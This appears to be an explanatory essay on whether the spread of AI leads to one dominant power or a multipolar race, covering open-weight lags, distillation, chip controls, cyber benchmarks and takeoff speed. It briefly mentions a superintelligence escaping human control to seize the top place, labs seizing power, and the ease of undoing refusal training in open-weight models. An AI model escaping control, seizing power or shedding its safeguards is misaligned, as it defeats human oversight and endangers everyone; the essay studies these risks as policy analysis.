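# Does the Spread of AI Lead to One Dominant Power or to Many, and What Would That Mean for War?

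## What would a dominant power or a multipolar race in AI be?

The speed at which artificial intelligence (AI) spreads could affect the risk of war, because it helps decide who holds power. Dangerous capabilities appear first in a few laboratories and later reach other firms, states and groups. If they spread slowly, one party may get far ahead of everyone else, while a fast spread may give many parties the same means of harm at about the same time. Either outcome, or the struggle over it, could lead to war between the strongest states. Such a war, fought with nuclear weapons or with weapons that AI helped to invent, could conceivably cause human extinction.

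Any of these links may fail. A lead can fade before its owner turns it into power, and power can shift without a great war, as it did when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Even a war that killed vast numbers of people might leave most of humanity alive.

### Basic terms

Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more states, firms, groups or individuals, whether by release, copying, theft, trade or independent development. The word comes from nuclear policy. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, was a case of proliferation. It raised fears that many more states would build nuclear weapons, but most of them never did.

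The frontier consists of the most capable AI models at a given time, including any that a company such as OpenAI has trained but not released to the public. The lag is the time a follower takes to gain a capability after it first appears at the frontier. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Lags in AI are usually measured in months. Open-weight models shorten lags because anyone can download, run and modify their parameters (the numbers set during training). The Chinese company DeepSeek releases models this way.

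Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. The same system could draft a treaty and debug a missile's guidance software. Definitions differ slightly, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the threshold at the level of the most competent humans on most tasks. Superintelligence would far exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the paper suggests it could do so by as much as people exceed frogs or fieldmice. A system that did ten years of a weapons laboratory's research in a month would be a candidate. In a 2023 survey cited in the paper, 2,778 AI experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and estimates of when AGI will arrive have since become much earlier.

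A great power is a state able to fight a major war against any other state, today chiefly the United States, China and Russia. All three have nuclear arsenals. An arsenal is hard to defeat if it provides a secure second strike, which is the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. A missile submarine hidden in the Pacific provides this ability because an attacker would have to find it before destroying it.

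Extinction means that every human being dies, as every Neanderthal did. A catastrophe leaves survivors, however few. The Black Death, which killed a third or more of Europe's people, was a catastrophe, and a nuclear war that killed five billion people would be one too.

### What it would mean to dominate

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a single AI project might dictate the future. To do so, it would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) offers a stricter test, under which the holder must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. Against a nuclear-armed rival, that would include a countermeasure to any submarines hidden at sea.

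A dominant power is a single state, firm or coalition that meets this standard. In a multipolar race, several parties stay close enough that none can dominate the others. Firms are included because they, rather than governments, build the frontier models. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal warns that laboratories with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power.

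*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares such an advantage to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. If only one country had superintelligence, its rivals might stand as little chance against it as the Aztecs did against the Conquistadors. The comparison is imperfect, because the Spanish may not have won through technology alone. In *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one member pointed out that a few hundred Spaniards had toppled large empires twice, which makes luck a poor explanation. Others replied that epidemics were a major cause of the victories and that many local rebels had joined the invaders. Both sides have a point, and Bostrom's definition allows for both because it counts "other advantages" along with technology.

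A dominant power could become a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone had an interest in obeying and enforcing. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent states may be unable to solve. Bostrom adds that a singleton with good enough surveillance might last for ever.

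Ordinary hegemony is much weaker. In the 1990s the United States was by far the strongest state, yet Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads, and in 1998 India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons against American wishes. A hegemon leads other states and often gets its way, but it cannot disarm them at will or set their taxes. Scholars of international relations call a world without an authority above the states "anarchy", and hegemony leaves anarchy in place. Rendall and colleagues write that a state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence could take the world "from anarchy to hierarchy". They add that a superintelligence that escaped human control might take the top place itself.

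A decisive strategic advantage and a singleton can also exist separately. A singleton could grow out of a treaty, without conquest. The holder of a decisive advantage might decline to use it, as some people think the United States did during its atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. That monopoly may never have been decisive, though, since the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its army, territory and industry to Germany. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a use of the advantage between restraint and conquest, in which the winner forcibly stops every other AI programme but otherwise promises to leave its rivals alone.

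Powerful AI also does not create a dominant power by itself. Grace notes that the copies of one AI system might together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different owners might control different copies. This is what usually happens when a company sells a useful technology. A state that kept AGI to itself would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and could fail to do so, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

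### Four things that spread

Model weights, methods, chips and finished weapons or tools each spread at their own pace, so "AI" is too broad a term for what proliferates.

A model's weights are its parameters, stored in a file. Copying the file may take hours, and a developer that has published it cannot recall it. Weights don't spread until their owner releases them or someone steals them, but then they can spread suddenly. A model can stay with one company for a year and be all over the world the following week.

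Methods are the algorithms and training techniques that produce a model. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, describes them as non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. They spread through papers, published code, and researchers and interns who change employers. But copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, so its originator has a short monopoly even without secrecy. Rivals acquire methods gradually, with no single date of acquisition.

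Chips are physical objects, so a chip in one data centre can't be used in another. Few countries have the factories needed to make the best chips, Taiwan being the most important, and governments can block the export of chips. Ownership is therefore lopsided. According to Segal's figures, in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the total computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 per cent.

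Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have changed their view of how far this scarcity lets governments control AI. In *AI and Geopolitics*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) argued that AI lacked the chokepoints on which nuclear non-proliferation relies, because data and computing power were widely available to companies of all sizes. Two years later, Pavel and Ke treated export controls on chips as a policy that could determine how many actors build advanced AI. The later view fits the distribution of chips better, at least while frontier models need enormous amounts of computing power.

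The scarcity of chips also limits what a follower gains from algorithms and model weights, which are easy to copy. Bostrom reasons that if everyone has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences are in computing power and data. A state that stole an AGI's weights but owned few chips could run only a few copies of it, while the victim ran millions.

Finished weapons and tools vary most in how easily they spread. Attack software can spread as fast as model weights and may need far less computing power to run. Drone fleets spread more slowly because someone must still procure and manufacture the drones and train people to use them, however capable the AI that designed them. Engineered pathogens fall in between, since their designs are information but someone must still make them in a laboratory. Two rivals may therefore have equally good models but very unequal armed forces, or unequal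 models but similar forces.

### Who builds it and who gains

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, July 2025) arranges eight scenarios on two axes. The first is how centralised AGI development is, from a single leading actor to many. The second is the effect on the balance of power.

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
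|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race closely** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The team drew on published work and 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. It picked scenarios for the size of their impact rather than their probability, so the table lists possible outcomes without estimating their likelihood. The table's axes also interact. Cheaper training makes it harder for one country to dominate, and decisions such as export controls change how many countries can take part.

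"The New '90s" is the scenario closest to a dominant power. AI is much better at finding holes in computer security than at fixing them, so the American government takes direct control of its development and decides against wide release. Rivals fall more than a year behind in creating AGI and years behind in putting it to use, perhaps because export controls limit their supply of chips or because tight security keeps their spies out. Washington then decides who may have the technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the phrase "eternal 1991", which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has used to express a similar hope for the democracies together. Both names recall a decade of hegemony, and Pavel and colleagues assume only that adversaries become too weak to challenge American leadership, which is much less than complete world domination.

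In "Cold War 2", the United States and China each try to keep chips and research from the other, but both build roughly equal AGI. The scenario counts as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. Each side tries to lock other countries into its own systems. Many drones, uncrewed ships and AI-driven cyber weapons operate around Taiwan, where one misjudged encounter could start the fighting. The contest stays between two parties because only large firms and states can pay for the data centres. If AGI proved cheap, the result would be "The Wild Frontier", in which companies, criminals and radicals have it too. Both scenarios are in the table's top row, though a standoff between two governments has little in common with a world of thousands of armed groups. Segal describes the current AI world as bipolar.

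"The Corked Bottle" begins with an accident, such as an AI malfunction that wrecks critical infrastructure. Frightened governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and opens data centres to international monitoring, somewhat like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty slows the technology but doesn't change the rivalry between the United States and China, which both join and then quietly evade it. Verification is patchy, so each watches the other for signs of cheating, such as an unexpected scientific breakthrough or a burst of economic growth. Pavel and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, though both would be safer if neither cheated.

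### Why neither outcome is peaceful by definition

A true singleton would rule out war between great powers, since it would leave no independent great powers to fight, but creating one could itself lead to war. Bostrom warned in 2005 that trying to create one by force while opponents still have significant power could be costly and risky, and that trying to prevent one could be too. In RAND's eighth scenario, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China watches an American lead grow, fears that it will fall behind permanently, and takes radical action, perhaps against Taiwan, much as Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 when it feared economic strangulation. China acts because it expects American dominance, before anyone has achieved it, and such expectations have long been a cause of war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*,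 therefore want the United States to put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race.

One party in a race may break away, especially if an early lead in AI compounds, and then the dangers of the transition to dominance return. Even a stable balance among the strongest would be uncomfortable for everyone else. Bostrom compares it to seventeenth-century Europe, where small principalities sought safety by joining whichever strong coalition seemed likely to win. Balance also doesn't protect against weapons that are easy to use and very hard to defend against, such as Bostrom's example of an engineered microbe that almost anyone could make. With many independent actors able to make it, someone would probably release it eventually, in a war, in a blackmail attempt or by accident.

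## How fast do advanced AI capabilities spread?

In 2026, open-weight models usually gained an ability three to seven months after it first appeared in a closed model, which users can reach only through its developer's servers. Open-weight models trail the frontier by longer than this, because laboratories have their strongest models for some time before the public does. Most of the best closed models are American and most of the best open-weight ones are Chinese, so the three-to-seven-month gap is also a rough measure of how far China trails the United States.

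### How capabilities leave a laboratory

AI capabilities spread most abruptly when a developer publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, did with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the developer of an open-weight model can't recall it, monitor its users or ban them, and anyone who has the weights can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

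How much AI capability spreads through open models depends on company policy, which changes often. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that measures trends in AI, gives examples of companies moving both away from open models and toward them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, championed open models in 2024, but the company later backed away from them. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after the success of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025.

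Distillation lets a follower copy much of a model's behaviour without its weights. With ordinary paid access, the follower can send a stronger model many questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

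Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. On AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent. A model with 32 billion parameters that learned from its answers scored 72.6 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than on other work. A model probably still needs to learn from its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task. According to a guess in Epoch's essay, distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs several-fold, which would help a great deal but would not make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

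Methods spread through publication, and sometimes the news that a method works is enough for others to reproduce it. The essay compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one laboratory succeeds, the others know that the effort is worthwhile. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several companies built their own within months, some using several times less computing power for training. But even a company that understood a new method on the first day would have to train a model with it, which might take three months.

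People who change jobs carry knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Some researchers have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, but others leave universities and small firms for the leading companies, which pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Hiring may therefore help the leading companies as much as those behind them.

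Someone who steals a model's weights gets the same access to the model that an open release would give. A spy could break into the company's network, or an employee could copy the weights. The best-known leak happened in early 2023, when Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers and someone posted them online within about a week. A government that stole a frontier model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, so comparisons of public models would not reveal it.

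### Cheaper computing

Capabilities would spread even if nobody leaked or copied anything, because computing power gets cheaper and algorithms need less of it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Under the "access effect", the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls, so more actors can afford it. Under the "performance effect", every actor, including the leader, gets more performance from its existing budget.

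Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a model, a follower spends $100 million, and efficiency triples every year. After about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3), efficiency has risen tenfold, and the follower can build what the leader built at the start (the access effect). By then the leader's $1 billion also buys ten times as much effective computing power (the performance effect), so the follower still has a tenth of the leader's. The access effect matters most for a danger with a fixed threshold, such as the ability to design a particular pathogen, because many actors will eventually be able to afford it. The performance effect matters more for dominance, which depends on relative strength. Because of it, the biggest spenders will also usually discover a dangerous capability first.

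Epoch AI found that the price per token at a constant level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, which is fast but still far too slow to explain lags of a few months. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) combined. Efficiency alone would have to rise a thousandfold a year to close a tenfold gap in four months. Either copying and distillation explain much of the catching up, or total spending exaggerates the difference between the companies' individual models, and probably both are true.

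Cheap hardware brings fairly recent capabilities into people's homes. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, then cost under $2,500. The largest open-weight models don't fit on it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which at one byte each would need roughly thirty times the card's memory. Epoch adds that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests than large ones, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

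### The measured lags

The broadest measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of them. The average lag was four months, or 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

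An October 2025 analysis by Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. Comparing this with the later average gives only weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one only five months.

The newest general figures come from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December. Raschka used a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, he measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights became public.

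| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Summer 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

These lags show no steady trend. The best American open-weight model, made by Amazon, is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so American companies' caution about releasing weights does little to stop such models from spreading.

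For the risk of war, general ability matters less than specific dangerous skills. Of these, researchers have measured hacking best. The first of AISI's two kinds of test consists of 70 short tasks, such as taking apart a program to see how it works or exploiting a flaw in a website. The tasks range from novice to expert level, and the model gets five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models of February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, so it lagged them by four months.

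AISI's second kind of test is a "cyber range", a simulated company network that a model must break into and cross without help. One range requires a 32-step attack through about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. A model that is good at hacking may also get stuck because it plans badly over a long task. Together, the two kinds of test suggest a lag of 4 to 7 months, shorter than the 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models AISI tested internally in 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

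Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later estimate, at the upper end of AISI's range. It is based on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index in October 2026, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By then the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

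### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of catching up. Epoch's four-month lag would become six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score, rather than one too close to distinguish. The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until the next good open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later.

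Lags also depend on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. Chinese progress on general benchmarks can therefore be a poor guide to progress in dangerous skills. In May 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted this with Amodei's estimate. The benchmark results don't contradict his estimate, because he was talking about hacking. The later cyber measurements overlap with the lower half of his range.

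Well-known benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of open-weight models. These models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers haven't seen, and Epoch AI suspects that their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Epoch also tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, which closed models handled best.

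All of these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model. A government preparing for an attack would want to know how long followers will take to match today's frontier. scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this forecast depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up research. The future lag will equal the past one only if followers keep the same pace.

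The true lag is longer than any of these numbers because leading companies have models they have not released. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. An open-weight model that matched o3 three months after that release would have looked three months behind OpenAI, but the actual lag would have been almost seven months. Epoch's index also leaves out models with too few public test results, and the leading companies never release some of their best models. Followers have unreleased models too, which partly offsets this effect in comparisons between laboratories. Moonshot, for example, was offering Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers in October, before it published the weights.

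### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave only selected organisations access because it was so good at hacking. AISI counted Mythos and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in finding them. Of all recent AI capabilities, this is the one we would most expect to spread slowly.

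Six months later, no open-weight model had quite matched Mythos Preview. Epoch's October scores put it at 165 and GLM-5.3 at 160. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported the first open-weight model to equal Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Kimi's weights came out about five months after that release. AISI did not compare Kimi with the older Mythos Preview, but Mythos 5 is probably at least as capable, so Kimi has probably matched Mythos Preview too, after about seven months.

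*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) describes the small number of runs behind the match. On a small simulated company network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These numbers are too small to rank the two models, but they suggest that neither is far ahead. No human defenders were protecting the networks, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-guarded one. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it.

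The frontier had advanced by then, and two newer OpenAI models had already broken into AISI's hardest network, which neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

### What slows the spread

When only approved customers can use a model, followers can't download it or easily collect its answers for distillation. Governments can impose such restrictions, as the US did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic bar foreign nationals from Mythos. Companies that publish weights have also begun to delay releases, but only briefly. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Rules on open-weight models are looser than those on closed models. The White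 House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

American companies and officials are also trying to stop distillation. Companies can close suspicious accounts, but users can open new ones or buy access through a third party. In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive without stopping states from doing it. It also says Chinese laboratories have strong researchers and models of their own, so they would still make progress without learning from American models' answers.

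Controls on chips may slow followers more. Chinese companies that couldn't legally import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, lists rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation as three routes that Washington and the American laboratories moved to close in November. An illustration in the newsletter shows the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine, though this is only a guess. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, reported from unnamed sources that Moonshot also expects to slow down, with the time between its major releases doubling to a year or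 more if it loses access to rented chips entirely. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out before the rule took effect, so none of the measured lags reflects the rule yet.

China can't easily replace the missing chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are weaker and it makes fewer of them. In *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, Shilov (2026) reports that Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand in China.

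Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has roughly 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Buildings and electricity are less of a problem for China than chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. Those totals include data centres that do no AI work, but a gap of a little over two to one is much smaller than the gap in chip production. If China learned to make good chips in large numbers, it would have data centres to put them in. Epoch AI thinks the gap in capabilities is unlikely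 to narrow much within two or three years, and is less sure after that.

### Having a model and running it at scale

The lags measure how long a follower takes to get a model of a certain quality, not how many copies it can afford to run. A single task now costs very little to run. In AISI's July tests, one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which got less far. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, so a thousand would cost about $42,000, which a criminal group could afford as easily as a government.

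Other uses need far more computing power. A state that wanted AI to run a large weapons programme, or to help invent the next generation of AI, might need to keep many thousands of copies working for months. That takes data centres on the scale of the leading companies'. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold each year. Better software also lets the same hardware do more, which most benefits whoever owns the most chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

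China could therefore be five months behind in the quality of its models and much further behind in the number of copies it can run. For now, the gap in copies has limited effect on the gap in quality. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that AI's help with AI research was perhaps noticeable but had not changed the competition, and expected that to change within a few years. A company that can run more copies of a better model would then improve its models faster, and its lead could grow even if nobody's share of the chips changed.

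## When does a lead in AI grow instead of fading?

A lead in AI grows when the leader's research speeds up by more than followers can make up by copying. If AI did most of the research, the leader might make five years of progress, at today's pace, in six months. A follower six months behind would then be much further behind in ability than it is now. By late 2026, AI had probably begun to speed up AI research, by a factor of nearly two at one leading company. That is too little to turn the present lags into dominance, but it could be the start of a larger speedup.

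### Takeoff speed and the number of leaders

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used "takeoff" to mean the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and he compared its length with the gap between the leading project and the next one. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins, even if the second is only a few months behind. If it lasts decades, many projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none is likely to dominate. A takeoff of months or years could go either way.

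A very fast takeoff would probably need an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Whether this process speeds up or dies out depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

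*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares AI self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear pile, which grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average and dies out if it leads to fewer. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago reached 1.0006 in 1942, and its output doubled every two minutes. If a few of the neutrons had not arrived late, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. AI research also has slow steps, such as building chip factories, and an AI that could improve itself without waiting for them would improve much faster.

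Many people doubt that a single AI project will pull far ahead of the rest. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) summarizes their view before responding to it. They argue that sudden jumps in technology are rare, and that one project is very unlikely to invent more than the rest of the world combined. AI should therefore develop as industry did, with steady growth in many places that trade with and steal from one another. Several projects would always be close behind the leader and could unite against it. People who hold this view often cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster".

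Kokotajlo accepts Christiano's forecast but thinks one project could still dominate. Several times in the past 300 years, he argues, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and the Germany of 1939 would have overwhelmed the armies of 1910. No country ever got thirty years ahead of its rivals. But if history ran ten to a hundred times faster, thirty years of change would take between about four months and three years, and a technology project can keep a lead for that long. He saw at least a 30 per cent chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future.

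The leading AI project could extend its lead even if its rivals together made more discoveries. In Kokotajlo's simple model, each project publishes some of its discoveries and keeps the rest secret, and everyone can use whatever anyone publishes. Suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a year, nine rivals make 10 each (90 in total), and every project keeps half of its discoveries secret. After five years, the leader has 30 secret discoveries and each rival has 25. If discoveries also help in making new ones, the gap grows faster.

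England tried to hoard its early industrial technology and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo replies that an AI project leaks less than a whole economy, and that the Soviet Union needed four years to match the American atomic bomb even with spies inside the Manhattan Project. His answer to the threat of a coalition is weaker. He argues that AI researchers would find it hard to share their progress across a coalition, and that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. With the second argument, he concedes that the original leader might lose. His military examples compare forces that already had their ships and aircraft, whereas an AI project five years ahead in research might not have built anything yet.

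### What a six-month lead could be worth

Suppose a leader reaches a threshold at which AI takes over most of its research and multiplies its pace by m. A follower L months behind, moving at the ordinary pace, reaches the same threshold L months later. By then, the leader has made mL months of progress at the ordinary pace. If L is 6, close to the lag in hacking ability that Mantell and Stewart reported, and m is 10, the leader is 60 months, or five years, of ordinary progress ahead.

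From then on, the follower's research is also ten times as fast, and the gap stops growing. The follower will still take six months to reach the leader's present level, but until then it faces a rival whose technology is five years ahead.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In each row of this table, the follower starts six months behind and the leader's research starts at ten times the ordinary pace. Once the follower crosses the threshold, its research goes through the same changes of pace as the leader's did.

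| What happens to the leader's progress | Lead when the follower reaches the threshold | Lead six months after that |
|---|---|---|
| Its pace stays at ten | 60 ordinary months | 60 |
| Its pace stays at ten, but a tenth of its progress leaks to the follower | 30 | 24 |
| Its pace halves every two months | 25 | 3 |
| Its pace doubles every three months | 130 | 519 |

In the second row, leaks double the follower's pace, so it crosses the threshold after three months instead of six. If a tenth of the leader's progress always leaks, the lead when the follower reaches the threshold stays below 60 ordinary months, however large m becomes. But Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to continue at a human pace, because people will still be doing them. If leaks only ever double the follower's pace, a leader working a hundred times faster than normal gains a lead of 300 ordinary months, or 25 years. Theft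 of the model's weights fits neither pattern, because one stolen file could erase most of the lead in a day.

The third row shows diminishing returns, as the best ideas run out. The leader is about two years ahead at first, but the follower soon makes the same discoveries and nearly catches up. A government in the leader's position would have only a few months to use its advantage. In the last row, progress keeps accelerating. The follower is still six months behind, but the leader makes more and more progress in those six months.

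Assuming a sharp threshold probably exaggerates the lead, because AI takes over research gradually and speeds up followers as well. If the follower were already working at five times the ordinary pace when the leader reached ten times, it would need only 1.2 months to get to where the leader had been. The leader would then be ahead by 12 months of research at the ordinary pace, instead of 60.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

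The best evidence on the size of m comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because those companies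 tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

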